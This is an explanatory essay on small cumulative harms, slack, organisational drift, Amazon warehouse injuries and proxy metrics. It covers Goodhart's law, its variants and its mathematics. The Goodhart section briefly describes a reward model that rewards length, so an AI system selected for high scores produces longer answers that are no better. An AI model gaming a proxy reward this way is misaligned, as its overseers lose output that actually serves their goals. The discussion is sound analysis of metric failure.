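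Quinn thought the man's preferences were natural, but rejected the idea that he should simply take the better option each week. Instead, he should decide at the outset on a reasonable place to stop, perhaps setting 50, and stop there. When he arrives, one more step will look as attractive as the earlier ones did, but he knew it would when he made the plan. He has learned nothing new, so he has no good reason to abandon it. A critic can fairly ask why he should follow the plan over what he now prefers.

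Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in "Self Torture and Group Beneficence" (1997) that Quinn's argument goes wrong earlier, and that standard theories can handle the case. Two settings may seem identical when the man compares them once, but his reports of pain would differ on average if he tried each many times. He might rate setting 400 at 40.0 out of 100 on average and setting 401 at 40.1, with individual ratings varying by several points. No single comparison would reveal that difference, but it is still a reason against moving up.

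Suppose each step in Quinn's story makes the man slightly less comfortable, by one unit, and the nth payment is worth 100/n units to him, because extra money matters less as he gets richer. The 50th payment is worth two units, so he should take it, but the 200th is worth only half a unit. He should stop at about 100, where he is roughly 419 units better off than at the start. If he carries on to 1,000, he ends up about 251 units worse off than at the start. The numbers are invented, but the example reproduces everything strange about Quinn's story without any intransitive preferences.

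This is the simplest solution, but it relies on a disputable claim about pain. Someone might object that pain is simply what a person feels, so two settings that feel the same to him hurt equally, even if his average ratings for them differ. The objection has some force for pain, but none for lost money, longer waits or wrongly refused claims, which are harms that occur whether or not people notice them.

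In "Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman look for a solution that works even if some steps really do make no difference. They compare the man's wish for a life without serious pain to a project such as writing a book. Taking one afternoon off won't stop a writer from finishing, but taking every afternoon off will. Such a project is *vague*, in that no particular afternoon decides whether it succeeds. The writer has to work on enough days, but not on any given day.

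In the same way, the man doesn't have to refuse any particular step, but he does have to stop while his life is still acceptably free of pain. He can therefore stop at an acceptable setting, even though he would prefer the next one if he compared only the two, and he needs no prior plan to justify stopping there. Tenenbaum and Raffman give a better explanation than Quinn of why stopping is rational, but they do less to help the man actually stop, since each week he can truthfully tell himself that one more step won't ruin anything.

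Software teams are better off than the self-torturer because they can usually reverse a launch. If he could turn the dial down, he could keep going until the pain outweighed the money and then go back. But he would never notice that point by comparing each setting only with the one before. He would need to compare his current setting with 0, and a holdout lets a platform make the equivalent comparison.

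### Parfit's harmless torturers

The self-torturer receives both the money and the pain. In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which many people each contribute a little to the suffering of others. He starts with a thousand torturers who have one victim each. Every day, each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain, and the torturer has obviously done something terrible.

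Now suppose each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Each torturer can argue that he has done nothing wrong, because an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people only if it makes somebody worse off, and nobody is worse off if they can't notice any difference.

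Parfit regarded that conclusion as absurd and saw two ways to resist it. One is to say that an effect can matter even if no one can perceive it. If each press adds a thousandth of the severe pain to each of a thousand victims, each torturer causes as much total pain as he did under the old method. This argument assumes that tiny harms to different people add up, which some philosophers reject.

The other response is that the effects of the single act are not all that matters. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, at least when the person acting knows that enough others are taking part.

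He distinguishes the two answers with a case in which only one torturer comes to work. The victims happen to be in pain already from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would produce, and the torturer presses his button once. If imperceptible effects count, his press is as bad as any other. If the wrong lies in what a group does together, he is not guilty of it, because he acts alone.

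Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, argued in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that the effects of a single act are enough to condemn it, as long as we consider what might happen and how likely it is. His main example is a shop that orders another 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing farmers to raise 25 more chickens, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken.

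Kagan thinks the torturers' case works the same way. If we ask a victim after every turn how much it hurts, his answers will go from "hardly at all" to "unbearably". His answer must change at some turn, so at least one turn makes a difference that he can report. Suppose each victim's answer changes at 10 of his machine's 1,000 turns. A torturer who doesn't know which turns they are has a 1 in 100 chance of changing each victim's answer. With a thousand victims, he should expect to make about ten people noticeably worse off, which is a strong reason not to press the button.

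In "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm: A Reply to Kagan" (2012), Julia Nefsky objected that a change in what the victim says need not reflect a change in what he feels. Someone labelling a long row of colour patches running from red to orange must switch words somewhere, even if the patches on either side look exactly alike to him. So Kagan hasn't shown that every such case contains a trigger. Even if there is one, the expected harm from a contributor's act may be too small to outweigh what he gains from it. The expected harm depends on how likely he is to hit the trigger and how bad the change is when he does, and neither has to match the average across all contributors.

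Nefsky's argument against Kagan is convincing as far as pain is concerned, but it does not clear the torturers of blame, and she did not intend it to. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she suggested that people can have a reason to act even if their act alone changes nothing, as long as the outcome is still open and might depend on whether enough people act that way. By the same reasoning, people can have a reason not to contribute to a harm that is not yet certain to happen.

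### An engineer whose change alters nothing noticeable

An engineer at the travel insurer wants to cut a line of help text from the claim form. The form will load slightly faster, and no test will find any effect on claimants. Over the year, 199 colleagues will make similar changes. If the torturers' defence is sound, all 200 engineers may make their changes, and nobody is to blame for the form claimants have to use by the end of the year.

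On Kagan's view, the engineer has to estimate the harm that the test could not measure. If she thinks that one claimant in 10,000 will give up because the line is missing, she should expect 300 people to lose their claims over a year. Her two-week test on 5,800 claims would more likely than not have included no such claimant. Arntzenius and McCarthy would also have her treat an undetected effect as possibly small rather than as zero. Neither view forbids the launch if its benefits outweigh that harm. An engineer who honestly estimates the harm of each change does not need to know what her colleagues are doing, unless their changes alter the effect of hers.

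Under Parfit's principle about groups, the engineer's removal of one line from a form may be harmless if nobody else is changing the form, but wrong if it is one of 200 such cuts. If each cut drives away 300 people a year, the total is 60,000, or 2% of all claimants. The principle applies only to people who know that enough others are contributing, and an engineer often doesn't know. Her managers do, or could easily find out, so most of the responsibility falls on them. Nefsky's later view would still give the engineer some reason to leave the line in, if restraint by enough people could keep the form usable.

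Quinn would advise the managers to decide in advance how much worse the form may get and to refuse further cuts once it reaches that point, however harmless the next one looks. Tenenbaum and Raffman would give the managers more freedom over which cuts to refuse, but would still require them to refuse at least one.

The disagreement between Kagan and Nefsky matters less for this engineer than for the torturers, because it concerns harms that consist entirely of how something feels, such as a page becoming slightly more irritating to read. A claimant who gives up loses a definite sum of money, as does a hotel that pays $5.25 for a click instead of $5. Google's pricing staff could not have used the torturers' defence, because each of their launches had a cost to advertisers that Google had measured as revenue.

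## Efficiency gains that use up spare capacity

Some changes do harm only when demand jumps or something breaks, whereas a hotel that pays 5% more for a click loses the money straight away. The harm is delayed because these changes use up *slack*, which is time, capacity or safety margin that a system does not use in normal running, such as a second cashier on a quiet morning or an empty hospital bed.

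Spare capacity looks like waste when a metric covers only normal conditions. If the travel insurer measures staff cost per claim decided, an hour in which a reviewer has nothing to read raises that figure, and cutting the hour lowers it. The cut will also pass a two-week A/B test unless claims surge during the test, as they would if a volcanic eruption grounded flights across Europe.

### What the last idle minutes are worth

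Suppose one specialist at the insurer reviews all claims with Portuguese medical records. The claims arrive at random times, and each takes her 12 minutes on average. Her *utilisation*, ρ, is the share of time she is busy. In the simplest model of a queue, handling times vary so irregularly that even a claim she is partway through needs another 12 minutes on average.

Let W be the average time from a claim's arrival to her decision, counted in units of 12 minutes. A new claim finds L others there on average, including the one on her desk. Each of those takes one unit and the new claim takes one more, so W = L + 1. A general rule of queues, Little's law, says that the average number of claims present equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Here that means L = ρW. Putting the two together gives W = ρW + 1, or

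W = 1 / (1 − ρ)

| Share of time busy | Paid time per claim | W | Average working time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.0 minutes | 5 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 13.3 minutes | 10 | 2 hours |
| 95% | 12.6 minutes | 20 | 4 hours |
| 99% | 12.1 minutes | 100 | 20 hours |

Each equal gain in utilisation adds more delay than the one before. Going from 80% to 85% adds 20 minutes, from 85% to 90% adds 40 minutes, and from 90% to 95% adds two hours. The savings also shrink. The last step in the table saves half a minute of paid time per claim but makes the average claimant wait 16 hours longer.

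A busy specialist also has little room for a surge. If 10% more claims arrive when she is 80% busy, the average time to a decision eventually rises from an hour to an hour and 40 minutes. If she is already 95% busy, claims come in faster than she can decide them, and the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts.

The formula is a theorem, so the only doubt is whether a real queue resembles the model. If every claim took exactly 12 minutes, the wait before the reviewer started on one would halve. If claims came in bunches, as they do after a storm, delays would be longer. Sharing a queue greatly reduces delays. At 90% utilisation, ten reviewers drawing on one queue would decide a claim in about 1.7 units on average instead of 10, and their average would reach 10 only at about 99% utilisation. A large operation can therefore run with proportionally less spare capacity than a small one,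 although its delays still rise sharply as it nears full utilisation.

The same model can be used to work out how much idle time is worth keeping. If an hour of a claimant's waiting counts for a fraction v of an hour of the specialist's pay, the total cost of pay and waiting is lowest when she is busy for a share ρ = 1 / (1 + √v) of her time. That is about 91% if v is one hundredth and 99% if v is one ten-thousandth. She should have no slack only if v is zero, and a manager who tracks only paid time per claim is in effect assuming that it is.

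### Systems tuned to the shocks they expect

A system can keep the same amount of slack and still become fragile if its designers move the slack to where they expect trouble. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied this in a 1999 paper and called the result "highly optimized tolerance". Their main example was a model forest on a grid, where sparks land more often in some places than others and each fire burns all the trees connected to it. A designer who places firebreaks to get the largest average harvest can grow more trees than a random layout would support and lose few to the expected sparks. But the forest becomes very sensitive to a gap in a firebreak or a change in where the sparks fall.

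In a simplified forest, four firebreaks divide a strip of 100 plots into five blocks, and a spark burns the whole block it lands in. If the breaks are evenly spaced, every fire destroys 20 plots. If lightning has only ever struck the western 20 plots, the manager can move the breaks to make four blocks of 5 there and leave one block of 80 in the east. Each fire then destroys only 5 plots, and annual losses fall until lightning strikes the east and destroys 80.

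The manager hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The tuned layout loses fewer trees on average as long as fewer than a fifth of the sparks land in the east. But years of western fires give her almost no evidence of how likely that is.

In the model, the fragility follows from the mathematics. Carlson and Doyle also showed that tuned designs tend to produce many small losses and a few enormous ones, a pattern called a power law, and found similar patterns in records of real wildfires. This similarity is weak evidence that tuning causes large losses in practice, since processes with no designer can also produce power laws. When people apply the idea to a company's software, it is only an analogy unless they can say which shocks the engineers tuned the software for and which they left out.

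### How organisations drift towards accidents

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, tried to explain how organisations lose their safety margins without anyone deciding to remove them. He described the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The business fails financially if it crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and they lose control of the process and may have an accident if it crosses the third.

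Inside the space, people keep trying slightly different ways of doing the job, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But managers push the work away from financial failure, and staff look for the easiest way to do it, so the movements add up to a drift towards the accident boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them going.

Backup defences can make the drift harder to notice. If a plant has several protections against the same accident, an operator who skips one sees no bad result and so has no reason to stop. The remaining safety margin depends on which protections other people have skipped. Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. He traced the disaster to people in separate departments and companies who dealt with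 loading, passenger numbers, timetables, berths and crew routines. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see how their decisions combined with everyone else's.

Rasmussen cited court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence that such accidents come from a systematic drift under cost pressure. The reports are good evidence about those four disasters but weaker evidence for the general claim, because an inquiry that begins with a disaster will nearly always find neglected defences, and nobody holds an inquiry into the companies that faced the same pressure and kept their safety margins. The distances on Rasmussen's diagram also have no units, so a manager can't use it to work out how close she is to the limit of safe operation. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift, which shows that the explanation is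 coherent but not that real organisations behave that way.

Rasmussen preferred to make the boundaries visible and let people practise working near them, rather than simply add more slack. He expected people to adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and thought it could be safer to work close to a boundary that everyone can see than to demand large margins that erode unpredictably.

### Work pace in Amazon's warehouses

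In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines bring tall shelving units to a worker at a station, who picks out the items customers have ordered. The units often arrive one straight after another, so the machines largely determine how much rest the worker gets between picks. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of the resulting injuries, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*.

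Amazon's software ranks workers by the number of items they process and sends automatic warnings to the slowest 5%. In October 2020, it warned only those working at less than half the expected rate, but the committee could not establish whether that limit still applies. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what each site's team achieves in a given week. This could produce the kind of drift Rasmussen described. If slower workers speed up to avoid a warning, the team achieves more, and the next expectation is higher. Confirming this would take several years of data on expected rates.

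The investigation's most useful evidence comes from Amazon's own studies, although the company gave the committee only eight internal documents about them. In the spring of 2020, Amazon suspended speed warnings and allowed unlimited unpaid time off in response to the pandemic. Total injury rates fell 40% below their 2019 level. Project Soteria, an internal team, analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 workers to find out why. It estimated that each additional 15 hours of flexible time off made a worker 15% less likely to report an injury. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first speed warning.

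The team asked to keep both pandemic policies. Senior leaders refused, and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries. The team estimated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries, but only if Amazon made several other changes that would give workers much more slack, including filling every post and increasing unpaid time off by more than 600%.

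These findings are suggestive, not conclusive. The pandemic changed many things at once, and a worker who is already in pain may slow down and receive a warning before reporting the injury. In 2022, the Soteria team proposed leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelving unit arrived, and Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check its analysis. Core AI found no significant causal effect of speed on injuries. Faster workers had fewer injuries, which Core AI thought might reflect the "frailty" of slower ones. It recommended dropping the trial of longer gaps, and Amazon did.

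Core AI's analysis had a similar weakness. It could not follow individuals over time, so it could not show whether injured workers had been slow beforehand or had slowed down because they were hurt. It also had no data on the speed Amazon expected of each person. The trial would have provided better evidence than either analysis, especially if Amazon had chosen the stations with longer gaps at random.

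A third study, Project Elderwand, put the upper limit for protecting the lower back at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, when the average picker was doing 2,398. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. The number of picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team may have assumed that risk is proportional to picks. Its other estimate, that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, would imply a reduction of only 3% or 4%. Amazon says a small trial showed that the software could not enforce the limit. The committee replied that the company could have lowered its expected rates instead.

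### The injury figures and Amazon's reply

In 2023, Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries needing more than first aid per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4.8 across all US warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the average was 5.4. But Amazon itself accounted for 79% of that group's employment and 86% of its injuries, according to *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024). Those shares imply that the injury rate at Amazon's large warehouses was about 1.6 times the rate at other companies' large warehouses, though this doesn't show that the pace of work is the cause.

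Amazon's main reply to the committee is that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as deliveries got faster. Instead, its US injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 75%. Amazon says its deliveries got faster because it moved products closer to customers, not because it pushed people harder. This is a good argument against treating quick delivery as proof of dangerous work. But it is weak evidence about the effects of picking speed, because fast picking can injure people however far the parcel then travels.

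Measuring from 2019 also makes Amazon's record look better. Its rate had jumped by 24% in the previous two years, so the 2023 rate was only about 10% below the 2017 rate. Nearly all of the improvement after 2019 had happened by 2020, when the rate was 6.59.

Amazon's argument is stronger on Washington state, where regulators had cited the company for unsafe work. A judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of the Soteria study, and ruled that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The committee reported that the state planned to appeal again.

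The best outside evidence is *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024), which found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its conventional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, partly because of the faster pace. One likely reason for this pattern is that robots remove much of the walking and heavy lifting and leave more of the repeated reaching. The data cover more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), and such a comparison can't prove that a particular robot hurt anyone. Still, a company that tracked only severe injuries would have recorded the robots as a success.

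Amazon reports that by 2025 its US warehouse injury rate was 39% below its 2019 level, after a 16% fall in the last year. Based on the committee's 2019 figure of 9.01 injuries per 100 workers, the 2025 rate would be about 5.5. According to IBTimes UK, the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found that Amazon's rate of serious injuries in 2024 was still nearly double that of other warehouses.

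Regulators have targeted undisclosed quotas. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 under its warehouse quota law, according to *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (Associated Press, 2024). In November 2026, New York's labour department began investigating the company's Staten Island warehouse. *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* (Irizarry Aponte) reports one worker's complaint that supervisors had told him to process 150 units an hour while managers privately called 250 the "new normal". Amazon says it follows the law and doesn't use fixed quotas.

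### The price of slower work

Spare capacity costs money. Warehouse automation can make workers two to four times as productive, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, told Fortune (2019) that such gains let the company charge customers less. ITIF's *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023) argues that robots also make supply chains more resilient, workers safer and deliveries faster.

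Elderwand's limit works out at 216 items an hour, compared with the average of 266. At $30 an hour, about what Amazon now spends on pay and benefits for a full-time warehouse worker, picking one item would cost roughly 13.9 cents instead of 11.3. Few customers would notice the extra 2.6 cents, but it adds up to $26 million for every billion items, before counting extra workstations or late deliveries. That might be worth the cost if the limit really prevented 19% of muscle and joint injuries, but if it prevented 3% or 4%, Amazon could probably do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

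Job rotation is one candidate. At a Washington warehouse in 2021, Amazon moved pickers to a different task for at least a quarter of each shift, and their muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Their picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the three-month trial it was higher than before. A short trial at one site could easily exaggerate the benefit. Amazon considered repeating it at eight more sites, but the committee found no evidence that it made the programme permanent.

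## Proxy metrics and the ways they fail

Staff cost per claim, items picked per hour and severe injuries per 100 workers are all proxy metrics, and a company can improve any of them while making something else worse. This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply and interest rates move together, then find that they stop doing so once it tries to use one to control the other.

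The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People usually attribute it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 article on audits of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin a year earlier and credits Strathern with popularising it. Under either wording, a metric can become a worse guide to the goal while progress towards the goal continues.

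A metric can fail even when it is measured perfectly and nobody cheats. When the travel insurer's team removed the explanation box, decisions did get faster, but the change caused harm because speed was not the same as the insurer's goal. This differs from random measurement error, such as a clock that sometimes runs a few minutes fast or slow, which averages out over three million claims. It also differs from deliberate gaming, such as staff marking claims as decided before reading them because their bonus depends on speed.

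### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways proxy metrics fail into four kinds. It uses the term "Goodhart's law" broadly, so chance errors and gaming also count once someone uses the metric to make choices.

In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scores also favours measurements that chance has pushed upward. Companies do this whenever they launch the winners of A/B tests. In the earlier test with a million users in each group, a gain had to reach about 0.55% to count as significant. A change with a true gain of 0.1% can pass only if chance adds at least another 0.45 percentage points, so every such winner looks more than five times as good as it is. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), a paper from Netflix, lists this exaggeration among the drawbacks of tests that are too small.

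The *extremal* variant occurs when the highest scores come from cases unlike those where people first observed the relationship. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes automatic essay graders that rely on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. These may be reasonable signs of quality in ordinary school essays, but computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words also scores well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. The latter is harder to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply outside the familiar range.

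In the *causal* variant, the metric and the goal are correlated, but raising the metric does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example with a reward model, a program that scores an AI system's answers in place of human judges. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The insurer would make a cruder version of this mistake if it began recording each request for documents as a decision. Its average time to a decision would fall, but nobody would get paid sooner.

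The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own aims. Some American school systems have used algorithms to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and some teachers and principals responded by altering the scores. As Thomas points out, this can harm honest colleagues. A teacher who takes over a class with inflated scores will appear to have made her pupils worse when their scores return to their real level, and she may lose her job.

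The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The first objection is historically fair, since Goodhart was describing relationships that break down, and chance error can mislead people even when the relationship stays the same. But the distinctions matter in practice because the remedies differ. The insurer can correct for lucky test results by discounting them, but a school can't use a standard discount to find out which scores somebody altered.

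### The mathematics of a noisy metric

Suppose a company is choosing among many possible changes. Let G be the true value of a change and M its value according to the metric, so that

M = G + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Both G and ξ average zero and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. Their variances, which measure how widely they spread, are a for the goal and b for the error. Their covariance, c, is positive if the error tends to be high when the goal is high and negative if it tends to be low.

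If the company keeps only the changes whose metric exceeds some high value m, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that their average true value is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of G and M, and the denominator is the variance of M, so the fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts the goal from the metric. The formula uses the cut-off m as the typical score of the chosen changes because, in a normal distribution, nearly all values above a very high cut-off lie just above it.

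With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is 4/5, so the expected goal rises by 0.8 for each unit of the metric. A change that scores 10 is worth about 8, and the other 2 are luck. The company can correct for this by multiplying every score by 0.8, which leaves the changes in the same order.

This metric is good at finding valuable changes. The top 1% of changes by M have an average true value of about 4.8, compared with 5.3 for the top 1% by G. But M is worse at separating the best changes from one another. The correlation between metric and goal is 0.89 across all changes, but only about 0.53 within the top 1%. As m rises further, that correlation falls towards zero, even though the average true value keeps rising.

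With the same variances, a covariance of c = 1 lowers the slope to 0.71 and c = −1 raises it to 1. The slope turns negative only if the error varies more than the goal and the two move strongly in opposite directions. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra unit of the metric comes with an average loss of a quarter of a unit of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out a negative slope by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. A real company would have to check that assumption, but it usually can't measure the goal well enough.

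### When very large errors are common

Values far from the average are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much less rare in a *heavy-tailed* one. Views of online videos are a typical example, since most videos get few and a handful get hundreds of millions.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a case in which the goal, G, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error has a heavy tail. In one version, the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. To score above m, a worthless change (G = 0) needs an error larger than m, while a perfect one (G = 1) needs an error larger than m − 1. The perfect change is therefore 5.7 times (2^2.5) as likely to pass when m is 2, but only 1.27 times as likely when m is 11 and 1.025 times as likely when m is 101.

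As the company demands higher scores, the average goal therefore rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at 0.5, no better than choosing at random. This would not happen if the error were normally distributed. A normal distribution has thin tails, so a change that needs slightly less error to reach the required score is far more likely to reach it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi define three cases by what happens to the goal as m rises towards its limit.

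| Case | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although its correlation with the metric falls to zero | Normal goal and normal error, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | Its average stays below some level short of the maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, with an unrelated heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when the goal is low |

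(El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.)

The strong case requires a link between the error and the goal. For example, a writer with nothing to report can promise anything in a headline, while a writer with a real story has to stay close to the facts, so the most clicked headlines could come mostly from the emptiest articles. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's mathematical example, the goal has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and changes with a low goal tend to have larger errors. With one choice of settings, the average goal among changes scoring above m is about 1/m² for large m, or 0.0025 when m is 20. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so a company can't judge the danger from the size of the largest errors alone.

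A metric that correlates strongly with the goal overall can still lead to a poor choice of system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants, using a metric that understated how strongly past recommendations would shape the user's taste. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among all versions was 56,539.

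The simulation exaggerates the danger, because its measure of satisfaction gives enormous rewards for near-perfect matches. A recommendation exactly on target earns 100,000 points, one that misses by 0.01 earns about 9,100, and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

The advice depends greatly on whether real errors have heavy tails. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a company whose metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should take at least the top 49%, and that safely taking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal example above, a correlation of 0.89 was enough for the top 1% by the metric to have about 90% of the value of the true top 1%.

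Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong case is plausibly the default when optimisation is intense, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But that is a guess about how errors behave, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list studies of the tails of real metrics as future work. Their theorems also describe a limit that a team choosing among a few hundred changes may never approach. Netflix's two-week forecasts, for example, rarely led to harmful decisions. Chou's method for combining a proxy with the true metric at Netflix assumes that the effects of changes are normally distributed, though he reports that his main conclusions also held in simulations with heavier tails.

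### Goals with several parts

One common source of the error ξ in the formula M = G + ξ is a goal with several parts, only some of which the company measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L attributes that people care about, such as the speed, accuracy and fairness of an insurer's decisions. The metric covers only J of them (J < L). All the attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully in use, raising one attribute means lowering another.

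Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if a system raises such a metric until it settles at the highest achievable value, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. That would raise the metric, so it could not already have been at its maximum.

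Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. The metric is revenue plus engagement quality. If the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, the metric is 2 and the goal is 16.

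At first, shifting resources towards the metric also raises the goal. When all four attributes reach 5, the metric is 10 and the goal is at its maximum of 20. Beyond that point, each gain in the metric is smaller than the loss in the other two attributes, so the goal falls. At the end, revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The metric has reached its maximum of 14.1, but the goal has also dropped to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

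The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases in which the goal can fall without limit. It requires, roughly, that pushing any attribute far enough makes the outcome either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Extra advertising revenue matters less and less, while each further cut to well-being matters at least as much as the last.

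These conditions are easier to meet in theory than in a company. A system that wastes resources can improve every attribute at once. If all four attributes start at 3, their squares add up to only 36, which leaves room to raise them all. Some attributes also help each other, as when faster claims processing gives reviewers more time for difficult cases. The theorem also assumes that the metric never changes and that the system optimises it to the limit, but managers often stop optimising or change the metric long before then.

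Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that any small enough step that raises the metric also advances the goal, provided that the metric covers the attributes where a small increase currently does the most good and the system wastes nothing. In the recommender example, this holds until all four attributes reach 5. After that, the company has to choose a different metric or stop, and it won't know it has reached that point unless somebody is measuring diversity and well-being.

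### Health costs as a measure of health needs

A proxy can fail without gaming or repeated optimisation. Thomas describes an attempt to use patients' medical records to find what predicts a stroke. Among the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The researchers' data recorded a stroke only if the patient had seen a doctor, received the right tests and had a stroke code added to their chart, so the model largely identified people who used a lot of health care.

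The best-known case of this kind comes from a 2019 study in *Science*, "Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations", by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. American hospitals and insurers were using commercial software to choose patients for extra-care programmes for people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. The software predicted each patient's costs for the following year and used the prediction as a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

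One study compared the scores that healthcare software gave 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Among patients who scored above the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, and the software treated that lower spending as lower need.

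An audit that checked only whether the software predicted costs correctly would therefore have found nothing wrong. Cost was a reasonable metric across all patients, but the formula's error term was systematically lower for Black patients, so cost understated how sick they were. This was not random measurement error, which would have affected both groups alike, and nobody was gaming the score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that always preferring sicker Black patients below the cut-off to healthier White patients above it would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

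Changing the target greatly reduced the bias. The researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the first model and 26.7% with the second. The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. A new score that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the bias, measured as the excess illness of Black patients at the same score, by 84%.

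The count of chronic illnesses is itself a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. That would tend to make the study understate Black patients' unmet need. The researchers also checked laboratory results and blood pressure, which depend less on how doctors record a diagnosis, and these also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

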